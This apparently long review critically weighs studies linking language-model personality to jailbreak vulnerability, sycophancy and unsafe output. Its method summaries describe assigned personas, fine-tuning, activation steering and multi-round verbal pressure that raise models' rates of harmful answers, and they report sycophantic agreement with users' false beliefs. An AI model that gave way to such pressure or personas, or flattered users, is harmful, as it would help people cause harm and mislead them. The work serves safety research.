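Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Better Angels of Machine Personality*, ran the early experiment that people most often cite as evidence of a link between a model's personality and how easily it is jailbroken. They used the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a popular questionnaire that sorts people into 16 types by four either-or choices: extraverted or introverted, sensing (attentive to concrete facts) or intuitive, thinking or feeling, and judging (inclined to plan) or perceiving.

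Their models were 16 variants of Llama-2-7B, one for each type, made by Cui, Lv and colleagues in *Machine Mindset* (2023). Cui and colleagues started from Alpaca, a public set of everyday requests. They used ChatGPT to match each request to the most relevant of the four choices, then to write two answers, such as an extraverted one and an introverted one. Each variant was trained on the four sets of answers that matched its type, then on questions and answers in which the model describes its own personality.

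Zhang and colleagues gave each variant the questionnaire 30 times with the options shuffled, then ran three published jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded more often against extraverted, intuitive and feeling variants than against their opposites. For extraversion, the gap was about 1.5 percentage points under the weakest attack, 10.5 under a stronger one and 15.9 under the strongest. The same attacks succeed against the ordinary chat version of Llama-2-7B 6, 61 and 80 per cent of the time, respectively. Zhang and colleagues suggest the human traits explain the pattern, since extraverts value interaction, intuitive people are open to new ideas, and feeling types tend to be agreeable.

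### What the questionnaire adds

Myers-Briggs types are a cruder measure than Big Five scores because they reduce each scale to two categories. If a trait follows a bell curve, splitting it at the middle reduces its correlations with other variables to about 80 per cent of their original size. None of the four Myers-Briggs scales corresponds to neuroticism. A small change in answers can also change the type of a person or model near the middle of a scale. *Do LLMs Possess a Personality?* (Pan and Zeng, 2023) gave the test to six models. One of them, Bloom-7B, chose 14 sensing answers and 12 intuitive ones. When the prompt included a description of a character, it chose 13 of each, and its type changed from sensing to intuitive.

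Single runs of the test agreed poorly with each other. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They chose to number the options, and when they swapped the option descriptions in this format, kappa ranged from −0.04 to 0.46 across 11 models. They also chose the Chinese version of the test, which may not have suited models built on Llama 2. When they swapped the option labels instead of the descriptions, Llama 2's kappa was 0.04 in Chinese and 0.47 in English.

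Averaging 30 runs removes much of this noise, but even a reliable score is not much use here. Cui and colleagues explicitly trained each variant to describe itself as its assigned type, so the questionnaire mostly measures whether that training worked. They also warn against treating its results as definitive.

The training only partly worked for extraversion. The variants rarely scored as introverted, perhaps because extraversion answers made up the smallest part of Cui and colleagues' behaviour data. The widely quoted gaps are therefore on the dimension where the variants differed least clearly.

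Zhang and colleagues compared only variants with clearly different scores on a dimension, and kept the two groups roughly equal in size. Because so few variants were introverted, the extraversion comparison must have used a small part of the 16. Leaving out variants with middling scores also makes a link look stronger than it is across all the variants. If this exclusion increased the standard deviation of the scores by half, a correlation of 0.30 would become about 0.43.

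### Personality or training data?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training examples are harmless. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that training Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, which also supplied the variants' everyday requests, raised its harmfulness score from 1.05 to 1.79 on a 1-to-5 scale.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, found a larger effect when they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to play 95 characters. The average refusal rate for plainly harmful requests fell from 98 to 75 per cent, and it fell further for more villainous characters. In a test with ten characters, fine-tuning lowered the Llama model's refusal rate under jailbreaks from 79 to 46 per cent but slightly raised the rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, although both refused fewer direct requests.

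The 16 Myers-Briggs variants were fine-tuned on different answers, and those differences could explain the gaps in their jailbreak rates. Every extraverted variant learned from the same set of extraverted answers, so together they are closer to one test of that data set than to several tests of extraversion. If ChatGPT happened to write more compliant answers when asked to sound extraverted, all of those variants would have learned to comply more. A fair control would be a variant trained on ordinary answers to the same requests. Several training runs for each type would show how much the rates vary by chance.

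That variation could be large enough to matter. Suppose the variants' attack success rates have a standard deviation of 15 points for reasons unrelated to personality, and each group has four variants. The gap between the two groups' averages would then have a standard deviation of 15 × √(1/4 + 1/4), or 10.6 points. A gap of 10.5 points or more in either direction would arise by chance about a third of the time, and one of 15.9 or more about 13 per cent of the time. The agreement between the three attacks adds little evidence, because a variant with weak refusals is likely to do badly against all of them.

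Two other results from the same study, on privacy and fairness, make a general effect of personality less likely because they reversed when the underlying model and language changed. Zhang and colleagues tested both the English-language variants and 16 Chinese-language variants built on a different model, though they didn't run jailbreak tests on the Chinese set. Feeling variants did better than thinking ones on both measures in English and worse on both in Chinese.

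They also gave the questionnaire to 11 pairs of ordinary models, each a base model and an aligned version that developers had trained to be helpful and safe. Eight of the aligned versions were more extraverted than their base models. If extraversion made models much easier to jailbreak, training meant to make these eight safer would also have made them more vulnerable. Nine aligned versions were more sensing, which does fit the finding that intuitive variants were easier to jailbreak.

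### Later experiments with training

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, used the Big Five and a more systematic design. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B separately on ten sets of conversations, one high and one low for each trait. The low-agreeableness set gave the lowest jailbreak rate. They then trained four models on it and, for comparison, on an equally large set of empathetic conversations. These were the jailbreak rates on 300 harmful requests:

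| | Before training | Empathetic conversations | Low-agreeableness conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 90% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 88% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 75% | 36% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 37% | 59% | 34% |

The largest fall was in the model that Cheung and Yang had used to choose the trait, and they had chosen it using the same set of requests. The falls for Qwen and SmolLM3 are small enough to be due to chance. But the last two columns differ greatly for every model, so the choice of conversations clearly matters.

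This is not evidence that disagreeable models are safer, because the disagreeable speakers in the training conversations were the users. Cheung and Yang measured safety, warmth and general knowledge, and did not test whether the models' own agreeableness scores had changed. Their scoring may also have picked up differences in style, since a program counted an answer as a successful jailbreak if it contained none of about 30 stock refusal phrases. (Personas that change a model's own agreeableness can shift safety results by 20 to 40 points, as Fitz and colleagues found, but experiments disagree about the direction.)

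Training a model to be warm has also given mixed results. It raised jailbreak rates in two of Cheung and Yang's four models. However, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), five warm models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. The same models became more likely to endorse users' false beliefs, so a change in personality can increase sycophancy without weakening refusals.

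The strongest evidence that personality training can make models safer comes from Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*. They trained models to disagree with 66 undesirable statements from personality inventories, such as "I insult people", while an algorithm altered the models' internal activations to push them towards agreeing. None of the statements mentioned a harmful request, but the attack success rate of Qwen3-8B still fell to nearly zero for direct requests and five kinds of jailbreak. On Mistral-7B, a shorter version of the training cut the rates by 82 per cent on average.

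Later tests undermine the conclusion of an earlier version of the work, *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), that positive traits directly cause the improvement. Merzouk and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on reversed answers, so that it agreed with "I insult people" and disagreed with "I love to help others". Its attack success rate on direct requests still eventually fell to 5 per cent or less. Training on randomly shuffled answers had the same effect, as did training on statements about unrelated traits such as artistic interests.

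All these alternatives damaged the model's general abilities much more than the main version did. At a similar attack success rate, the main version scored at least 19 per cent higher on a short knowledge test. A damaged model may be unable to write a useful harmful answer, so the low attack success rates don't prove that it learned to refuse. But they show that a model can learn to describe itself as unpleasant and still give fewer harmful answers.

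Conversely, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) report in *Behind Harmful Compliance* that a version of Qwen2.5-7B altered to comply with nearly all harmful requests had Big Five scores close to the original's. An auditor who relied on those scores would have missed the change.

### What it would take to rank ordinary models

Zhang and colleagues measured the default scores of 11 aligned models but did not jailbreak them. Other researchers have jailbroken many models without giving them personality inventories. Those studies show that models differ enough in how easily they are jailbroken to make ranking them worthwhile. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models on 250 prompts each and found significantly different attack success rates in 14 of the 21 pairs of models, whereas chance alone would produce about one such pair.

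It is much harder to show that a personality score predicts the ranking. With n models, a correlation is significant at the 5 per cent level if it is larger than

t / √(t² + n − 2),

where t is the critical value of Student's t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For 16 models, t is 2.14 and the threshold is 0.50. The table also gives the chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.20, the usual ceiling for broad traits in people.

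| Independent models | Smallest significant correlation | Chance of detecting a true 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.75 | 7% |
| 11 | 0.60 | 9% |
| 16 | 0.50 | 11% |
| 47 | 0.29 | 27% |
| 194 | 0.14 | 80% |

Small studies also exaggerate the links they find. If the true correlation is 0.20, a study of 16 models can find a significant positive correlation only when chance inflates it to at least 0.50. Anyone who reads only the significant results will therefore think the test predicts far better than it does.

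Running more queries on the same models does not solve this problem. *LJ-Bench* (2026) covers 16 models and 241,920 queries, or about 15,000 per model. That many queries can make each model's attack success rate very precise, but a graph of personality scores against those rates would still have only 16 points. Treating each query as a separate model would make the margin of error too small, because more queries reduce the error in measuring these 16 models but not the uncertainty about whether the pattern would hold for others.

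Models from the same family are not fully independent data points, because they share training data, methods and sometimes the same base model. Pan and Zeng found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared three of their four Myers-Briggs letters, as did two sizes of Baichuan. In Zhang and colleagues' study, three assistants that different developers had built on Llama 2 all moved against the general trend in similar ways. Related models are likely to have similar refusal habits for the same reasons. If one developer's models are both agreeable and easy to jailbreak, testing five of them provides little more evidence of a link between the two traits than testing one.

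A standard correction estimates how many independent models a sample is worth. If n models come in families of m, the effective number is about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ab),

where a is the share of the variation in personality scores that lies between families, and b is the same share for attack success rates. Zierahn and colleagues' 244 models came from 49 families, about five models in each. If both shares were 0.70, those 244 models would be worth about 83 independent ones. If families differed from one another but the models within each were identical, they would be worth only 49.

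Even a large sample of models could show a misleading correlation, because more capable models may differ from less capable ones in both their questionnaire answers and their resistance to attack. Suppose general ability correlates at 0.60 with agreeableness scores and at −0.60 with the success of direct harmful requests. Agreeableness and attack success would then correlate at −0.36 even if neither affected the other.

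The direction of the correlation could also depend on the kind of attack. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) reports that more capable small models are better at refusing openly harmful requests but more vulnerable to some disguised ones. If ability correlated at 0.60 with the success of a disguised attack, the same agreeableness scores would correlate with that success at 0.36. A convincing study would therefore have to adjust for ability and report results for each kind of attack separately.

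## Do models playing agreeable characters agree with users more?

In most of the small models researchers have tested, more agreeable characters agree with users more often than less agreeable ones, but only by a few percentage points. Models also tend to agree with users less when playing a character, even an agreeable one, than when acting as a plain assistant. Researchers can write hundreds of characters for one model to play, so comparing characters avoids the shortage of independent models. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) wrote 275 characters for *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* and tested them on 13 open-weight models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters.

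### Nine models out of thirteen

Each description covers a character's work, background and manner. The less agreeable characters include a private equity partner who buys struggling factories and strips their assets, while the more agreeable ones include a therapist who works with victims of domestic abuse.

The model first rated how well 40 statements about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy described the character. Half of the statements count against agreeableness, so a tendency to agree with every statement doesn't raise the score. The model then played the character and answered 4,950 prompts on 33 topics. In each prompt, a user gives an opinion, such as that schools should abolish grades, and asks the model to agree. Agreeing scored 1, disagreeing 0, and partly agreeing or partly disagreeing 0.5. The percentages below are averages of these scores.

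More agreeable characters agreed with users more in nine of the 13 models, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.87. Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with everything whichever character it played, so it had no variation to explain. The correlation was negative in the other three models. In their main tests, Shah and colleagues looked only for positive correlations and counted these three as null results, but all three are statistically significant in a two-sided test.

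The table gives results for seven of the models. The last two columns split the characters at the middle agreeableness score.

| Model | Correlation | Agreement with no character | Less agreeable half | More agreeable half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 36% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.85 | 12% | 3.2% | 9.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 46% | 24.6% | 32.8% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.42 | 41% | 14.6% | 19.8% |
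| MiniCPM4 8B | 0.22 | 48% | 39.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.20 | 37% | 61.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.48 | 39% | 41.0% | 39.5% |

A correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is. Llama's correlation was 0.87, and its agreement rate differed by 8.1 percentage points between the more and less agreeable halves of the characters. GPT-OSS's correlation was −0.48, and its rate differed by 1.5 points. The largest difference in any of the 13 models was 8.2 points, in Mistral. With no character, agreement ranged from 12 per cent in OLMo to 100 per cent in Qwen 3 0.6B, so the choice of model mattered far more than whether the character was agreeable.

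The abstract gives a much larger effect, a gap between the halves of up to 2.33 standard deviations. Shah and colleagues kept that figure when they published the paper at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026. In the text, they attribute it to SmolLM3 3B, but their results table gives 0.46 for that model. The largest value in the table is 1.28, for OLMo 3 7B.

Some of the weak results may be due to models scoring nearly the same on the questionnaire whichever character they played. Llama's agreeableness scores had a standard deviation of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.06 for Qwen 3 0.6B and 0.09 for Yi 6B. Yi's two halves contained 258 and 17 characters, which implies that at least 121 of the 275 had exactly the same score. Low variation does not explain the result for GPT-OSS, because its scores varied as much as Llama's and its more agreeable characters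 still agreed with users slightly less.

### One text behind both measurements

The agreeableness score in this experiment describes the character, not the model. The character description shapes both the ratings and the behaviour, as in Serapio-García and colleagues' experiment with social media posts, so the two can correlate even if the questionnaire adds no information beyond the description.

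Shah and colleagues' data could show whether the questionnaire adds anything to the character descriptions, because all 13 models rated the same characters. If Mistral's ratings predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama's own ratings did, the score would only measure the descriptions, and a person who read them could probably rank them just as well. If Llama's own ratings predicted its behaviour better, they would contain some information about how Llama in particular plays these characters. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

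Averaging also makes the correlations look stronger. Each character's agreement score summarises up to 4,950 replies, whereas the ceiling of about 0.30 that Mischel reported for people is for a single act. Llama's agreement scores averaged 0.05 across characters, with a standard deviation of 0.08. If every reply were either yes or no, single replies would have a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95), or 0.22. The correlation between agreeableness and one reply would then be 0.87 × 0.08/0.22, or about 0.32. Partial answers vary less and could raise it to about 0.46. Both figures are above Mischel's ceiling, the lower one only just, but characters ranging from asset-strippers to monks would be expected to produce a high correlation.

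### Why a high score can still mean less agreement

Someone choosing between characters for Llama 3.1 8B could use the agreeableness score to rank them. It would not help with the earlier decision of whether to give the model a character at all. Llama's agreeableness scores averaged 0.46, so the slope of the line that predicts agreement from agreeableness is

0.87 × 0.08 / 0.20 ≈ 0.35.

The line passes through the two averages. For a character with the highest possible agreeableness, 1, it therefore predicts an agreement score of

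0.05 + 0.35 × (1 − 0.46) ≈ 0.24.

Llama agreed with users 36 per cent of the time when it played no character. The most agreeable character possible should therefore agree with them about 24 per cent of the time.

The 24 per cent figure is an extrapolation, since a score of 1 is 2.7 standard deviations above the average. The same line predicts −11 per cent for the least agreeable character possible, so the real relationship cannot be a straight line. The correlation drops from 0.87 to 0.58 when it is calculated from the characters' rank order alone. Probably many characters have agreement rates near zero, and a minority of very agreeable ones accounts for much of the correlation. If agreement rises more steeply among those, 24 per cent is too low.

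The measured results support the same conclusion without extrapolation. Shah and colleagues' index of how far each character departs from the default implies that 273 of Llama's 275 characters scored at least 5 percentage points lower on agreement than the plain assistant. In all nine models with a positive correlation, even the more agreeable half of the characters agreed less on average than the model did with no character. The clear exception among the other four models was Gemma 3 1B, whose average agreement rose from 37 to 59 per cent when it played a character.

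A correlation across characters cannot show this kind of drop. An auditor who looked only at the correlation of 0.87 might advise against giving Llama a kindly persona, even though almost any persona would have made the model agree less on this test.

Shah and colleagues suggest that a persona anchors the model's behaviour, which is plausible because a private equity partner has more opinions to defend than a general assistant. But they did not test a character with a name, a job and no particular personality, so it is hard to tell whether the drop comes from the characters' views or just from having a character.

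### Agreeing with an opinion or giving up a right answer

The experiment barely concerns truth, despite the paper's title, because Shah and colleagues chose opinions that nobody can verify. A character who agrees with a user may simply share the user's opinion. A caring teacher, for example, might sincerely want to abolish grades. The therapist would presumably reject another prompt's claim that people who talk about their mental health at work are looking for attention. Part of the correlation could therefore reflect how well the chosen opinions suit kind characters.

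A researcher could separate deference from shared opinion by also presenting each character with the opposite view and counting only the cases where it agreed with both. The paper describes no such control. Han and colleagues did count switches between opposite answers, and they found that an agreeable persona had little effect. The two studies also used different models and descriptions, so the outcome measure may not be the only reason their results differ.

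*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses a stricter definition, counting agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim is false and as genuine when the claim is true. Under that definition, no reply to a pure opinion would count as sycophantic, which leaves out much of what people ask chatbots about. Cheng (2025) argues that affirming a user's actions or self-image can do more harm than agreeing with a factual error, and is hard to detect in a single reply because personal questions have no right answer.

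The scoring also adds some uncertainty. Shah and colleagues told the models to begin with one of four phrases, such as "AGREE because", and a program scored each reply by its phrase. If the phrase was missing, the program searched the whole reply for keywords, so a character who wrote "I could never agree with that" might count as agreeing. The paper refers to a check against human labels in an appendix, but the appendix contains no such check. Qwen 3 0.6B may have scored 100 per cent by repeating the first permitted phrase, which began with "AGREE".

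Giving half a point for partial answers also hides differences. A model that partly agrees with every opinion scores 50 per cent, the same as one that fully agrees with half of them and rejects the rest. GPT-OSS's scores stayed within a few points of 40 per cent for most characters, which could mean it hedged most of the time.

Rates from different sycophancy tests are not comparable, even for the same model. Llama 3.1 8B scored 36 per cent in this experiment when playing no character. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026), it took the user's side on about 96 per cent of 900 questions that made it choose between two answers.

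### Models trained to sound warm

Questions with right answers give a clearer measure of deference. Ibrahim and colleagues used them to test models trained to be warm. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the content. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. The original and warm versions then answered questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, with and without a wrong guess from the user.

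On plain questions, the warm versions' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. (The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the averages for the four sets of questions ranged from 4.9 to 8.6.) When the user suggested a wrong answer, the gap grew to 11 points, so only about 4 points of it reflect extra deference to the user. When the user mentioned feeling sad but suggested no answer, the gap was 11.9 points.

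To check whether fine-tuning itself had caused the extra errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points below the originals' to 3 points above. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced their average increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Their scores on general knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same, except that the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 8.6 points lower on general knowledge. Asking for warmth in the system prompt, which is closer to assigning a persona, had weaker and less consistent effects than training.

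Shi and colleagues dispute that warmth is to blame. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, once with the original replies and once with warm ones. The original replies often did as much damage. Llama's accuracy on common misconceptions fell from 74 to 65 per cent with either version. Warm training did not make the models noticeably more sycophantic than training on the original replies:

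| Share of 900 questions on which the model sided with the user | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 95.8% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 93.6% | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 95.7% | 97.9% | 97.0% |

These rates started so close to 100 per cent that the test could hardly have detected an increase. It also measured agreement with opinions, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues measured how users' wrong guesses affected factual answers.

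The cold versions learned from the same conversations and did not get worse, which is hard to explain if the conversations themselves do the damage. However, Ibrahim and colleagues made cold versions only of their three largest models, while Shi and colleagues trained small models on about ten times as many conversations. Both teams could be right if heavy fine-tuning on replies of any style harms small models and warmth harms larger ones. Settling this would require training large models on the unaltered replies and then testing them on prompts that include a user's wrong guess, which neither team did.

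### Is a warm style the same as agreeableness?

Ibrahim and colleagues gave their models no personality test, so nobody knows whether the warm versions would have scored as more agreeable. They measured warmth with a program that estimates whether a text is more likely to follow words like "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer. Shi and colleagues tried the same program on pairs of replies that people had rated for empathy. It picked the more empathetic reply only 31 per cent of the time, while guessing would be right about half the time. Sounding like a friend evidently differs from sounding empathetic, and agreeableness may differ from both.

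Agreeableness inventories mostly measure how someone treats other people. *The IPIP-NEO-60*, by Maples, Williamson and colleagues, presents a short version of the IPIP-NEO that measures the trait with statements such as "Trust others", "Love to help others" and "Get back at others", the last of which counts against it. A statement about friendliness, "Make friends easily", counts towards extraversion instead. None of the agreeableness statements is about giving way in an argument. UBC Sauder's *NEO Personality Inventory-Revised (NEO PI-R)*, a guide to a related inventory, describes agreeableness as a possible combination of friendliness and compliance. Training on warm replies could make a model friendlier without making it more compliant.

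The full agreeableness scale also includes a kind of honesty. Maples and colleagues' morality items include "Cheat to get ahead" and "Take advantage of others", which both count against agreeableness. An honest character has a reason to correct a mistaken user. Shah and colleagues left out morality and modesty and kept the four parts of agreeableness they considered relevant to sycophancy. A score from the full scale might therefore predict agreement with users less well than their score did.

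Low honesty alone could produce sycophancy. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) predicts that some agreement comes from a wish for harmony and some from calculated flattery, though these predictions are proposals for experiments rather than results. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) likewise argues that two models with the same sycophancy score can have different underlying problems and need different remedies. If so, screening for high agreeableness might identify models that avoid conflict but miss those that flatter.

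A researcher could test the link between warmth and agreeableness by giving the original, warm and cold versions of Ibrahim and colleagues' models an agreeableness inventory, in a separate conversation from the factual questions. If the warm versions scored higher and the cold ones lower, the inventory would be detecting at least part of what the training changed. If all three scored about the same, it would have failed to detect a change that made the models measurably easier to mislead.

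## Which assigned personalities make harmful answers more likely?

Models usually give more harmful answers when they play a careless or unkind character than when they play a dutiful or kind one. This was the result in three experiments that assigned characters in the prompt, although some models showed the opposite pattern. The results for extraverted and anxious characters conflict. In one of the experiments, a conscientious, kind character was almost harmless when a prompt described it, but gave unsafe answers to most requests when the researchers induced the same traits by altering the model's activations.

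### What each experiment counted as harm

In *Bullying the Machine*, Xu, Sanghi and Kankanhalli (2025) had one model verbally pressure another for five rounds to extract a harmful answer. The attacker was always Mistral 7B, and the targets were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3 32B. Each target was tested with no assigned character and as ten characters, each with one Big Five trait raised or lowered. The attacker used one of nine kinds of pressure or just repeated its request. Five harmful requests, with five runs of each combination, gave 11 × 10 × 5 × 5 = 2,750 conversations per target. A second set of 50 requests, with three runs of each combination, added 16,500 per target.

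A conversation counted as unsafe if Llama Guard 3, a program that classifies text as safe or unsafe, flagged any of the target's five replies. This makes the rate for conversations higher than the rate for single replies. If each reply independently had a 10 per cent chance of being flagged, about 41 per cent of conversations (1 − 0.9⁵) would count as unsafe.

*Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used single requests instead, about 380 across eight areas such as medicine, privacy and violence. Its 25 characters were ten with a single raised or lowered trait, ten with combinations of traits, four based on narcissism and similar "dark" personalities, and a neutral assistant. The study tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and two sizes of Qwen3.5, for a total of 5,568 combinations of model, character, subject area, run and way of inducing the character. Llama Guard 3 again judged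 the answers, so the two studies may share its errors.

Fitz and colleagues used multiple-choice tests rather than harmful requests. They told GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and two sizes of Llama 3 to have a low, medium or high level of each trait, then tested them on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), moral judgement (ETHICS), knowledge useful for weapons and hacking (WMDP) and general knowledge (MMLU). A low ETHICS score means that a model chose poor moral judgements, which is not the same as helping with a crime. Fitz and colleagues count a fall on WMDP as a loss of safety, but it could equally be a gain, because the model showed less knowledge that could be used to cause harm.

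### Careless and unkind characters

In all four models that Li and colleagues tested, low conscientiousness sharply raised the rate of unsafe answers, and low agreeableness raised it by varying amounts. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers when the prompt described the character.

| Character | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral assistant | 3.3 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
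| High conscientiousness | 5.4 | 19.3 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| Low conscientiousness | 41.4 | 42.0 | 35.2 | 47.0 |
| High agreeableness | 2.7 | 7.0 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Low agreeableness | 11.3 | 20.8 | 40.5 | 47.8 |
| High extraversion | 5.6 | 19.3 | 11.5 | 12.0 |
| Low extraversion | 20.9 | 13.8 | 16.7 | 16.5 |
| High neuroticism | 31.3 | 23.0 | 31.8 | 33.8 |
| Low neuroticism | 5.9 | 14.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

The characters ranked similarly from model to model in how dangerous they were. The rank correlation was 0.96 between the two sizes of Qwen3.5 and between 0.71 and 0.76 for the other five pairs of models. Reasoning before answering did not eliminate unsafe answers. Across ten prompted characters, two reasoning models, QwQ 32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, gave unsafe answers 23 and 22 per cent of the time.

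Some of the effect of low agreeableness may come from rude language. Hate speech is one of the 14 kinds of unsafe text that Llama Guard 3 detects, so it could flag a hostile character's answer as abusive even if the answer gives no dangerous help.

Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern on their five-request set. Averaged over the four models and all ten attack conditions, the unsafe rate was about 24 percentage points higher with the careless character than with no character, and about 14 points higher with the unkind one. It was 18 points lower with the kind character and 8 points lower with the conscientious one.

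Those averages hide large differences between models. Xu and colleagues ran a further test on 520 requests with only the two characters they considered most vulnerable, adding a Gemma 3 model. These are the percentages of unsafe conversations when the attacker only repeated its request and when it applied one kind of verbal pressure:

| Model | Repetition, no character | Repetition, low agreeableness | Repetition, low conscientiousness | Pressure, no character | Pressure, low agreeableness | Pressure, low conscientiousness |
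|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1 | 11.4 | 13.5 | 43.1 | 54.2 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.3 | 59.0 | 60.7 | 30.0 | 23.5 | 34.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 41.0 | 39.8 | 38.3 | 7.9 | 16.7 | 19.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.4 | 3.3 | 19.6 | 53.1 | 43.7 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 49.0 | 4.2 | 37.5 | 50.8 | 56.2 | 52.5 |

Low agreeableness raised the rate of harmful answers in six of the ten comparisons, and low conscientiousness raised it in seven. Each figure comes from a single run of 520 conversations, so when the rates are near 50 per cent, differences of less than about 6 points could be chance. Gemma's fall from 49 to 4 per cent is too large to be chance. The largest change in the table came from pressure, which raised Qwen 3's rate from 0.4 to 53.1 per cent with no personality assigned.

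In Fitz and colleagues' tests, assigning low conscientiousness lowered GPT-4.1's scores the most of any model's. Its TruthfulQA score fell from 83 to 44 per cent, and its five ETHICS scores fell by 26 to 34 points. Llama 3 70B lost 28 points on TruthfulQA and between 5 and 29 on the ETHICS tests. On TruthfulQA, Llama 4 Maverick lost 12 points, DeepSeek-V3 lost 5, and Llama 3 8B gained 1, although the paper describes losses of 20 to 40 points as the general result. When the researchers reworded the personality descriptions in several ways, the average gap between high and low conscientiousness was about 13 points on TruthfulQA.

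GPT-4.1's general knowledge score also fell, from 85 to 68 per cent. The description called the character lazy and careless, so the model may have answered badly on purpose. This could also explain its lower moral scores, which would then be poor evidence that a careless character is more willing to do harm. The experiments that counted unsafe answers are better evidence, because a model does badly in them only if it writes something harmful.

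### Extraverted and anxious characters

Xu and colleagues report that highly extraverted characters were substantially less safe and that anxious ones were, if anything, slightly safer. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that introverts were more dangerous than extraverts on three of their four models. They also found that anxious characters were much more dangerous than calm ones on every model except Gemma, where the gap was smaller.

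The evidence that an extraverted personality makes harmful answers more likely is weaker than Xu and colleagues' summary suggests. On the five-request set, the average rate of harmful answers with their extraverted character was less than 1 percentage point above the rate with no character. The extraverted character seemed dangerous mainly in comparison with the introverted one, whose rate was about 10 points lower. The highly open character, which they treat as a minor case in the summary, had a rate 6 points above the rate with no character.

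Some other evidence does count against extraversion. High extraversion lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3 to 9 points in all five of Fitz and colleagues' models, and Zhang and colleagues' extraverted variants were easier to jailbreak than introverted ones. But these experiments measured different things, and none explains why Li and colleagues' introverts did worse. Five rounds of pressure may affect a talkative character differently than a single request does. Using Li and colleagues' characters in Xu and colleagues' conversations would test that.

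### Having a character at all

In Li and colleagues' experiment, nearly every character gave unsafe answers more often than the neutral assistant. The only exceptions among the 96 combinations of character and model were the highly agreeable character on Llama and on Gemma. On Qwen3.5 9B, even a kind, warm character gave unsafe answers more than three times as often as the assistant.

Part of this increase may not come from the traits. The neutral prompt described the model as a helpful AI assistant, whereas the published prompts for the other characters described it as a person. Some models may refuse less readily when they play a person instead of an assistant. A prompt describing a person with average traits would have separated the two effects, but the experiment did not include one.

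Xu and colleagues' results are similar when the attacker only repeated its request. On the five-request set, only the kind character had a lower average rate of harmful answers than no character. Under verbal pressure, the rate with no character rose a great deal, and several characters resisted better. In Shah and colleagues' experiment on opinions, almost any character made Llama agree with users less. A character can therefore make a model both less deferential and more willing to answer harmful requests.

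### The same traits without a description

Li and colleagues also induced the traits by activation steering, which alters a model's internal activations while it runs. For each trait, they recorded the activations on 200 pairs of sentences, one showing a high level of the trait and the other a low level. They used the average difference between the high and low activations as a direction for the trait. Adding this direction to the model's activations should push the model towards the trait, and subtracting it should push the model away.

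On Llama 3.1 8B, the conscientious and agreeable character gave unsafe answers to 3.8 per cent of requests when prompted and 81.8 per cent when steered. Li and colleagues call this result the prosocial persona paradox. For the character low in conscientiousness, the rate fell from 41.4 per cent with prompting to 29.5 per cent with steering.

Steering made most characters dangerous on this model, with 16 of the 24 giving unsafe answers more than 60 per cent of the time. High openness alone reached 81.0 per cent, almost the same as the paradoxical character. Across all 24, the rank correlation between prompted and steered danger was −0.37, which is not statistically significant, so steering did not simply reverse the ranking.

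Steering might have produced a stronger personality than the prompt did. To check, Li and colleagues collected answers to 50 everyday questions and had another model rate how strongly the traits showed, from −2 to 2. Across three characters, the steered versions came closest to the prompted ones at the steering strength the researchers had already used, where the gap averaged 0.22 points.

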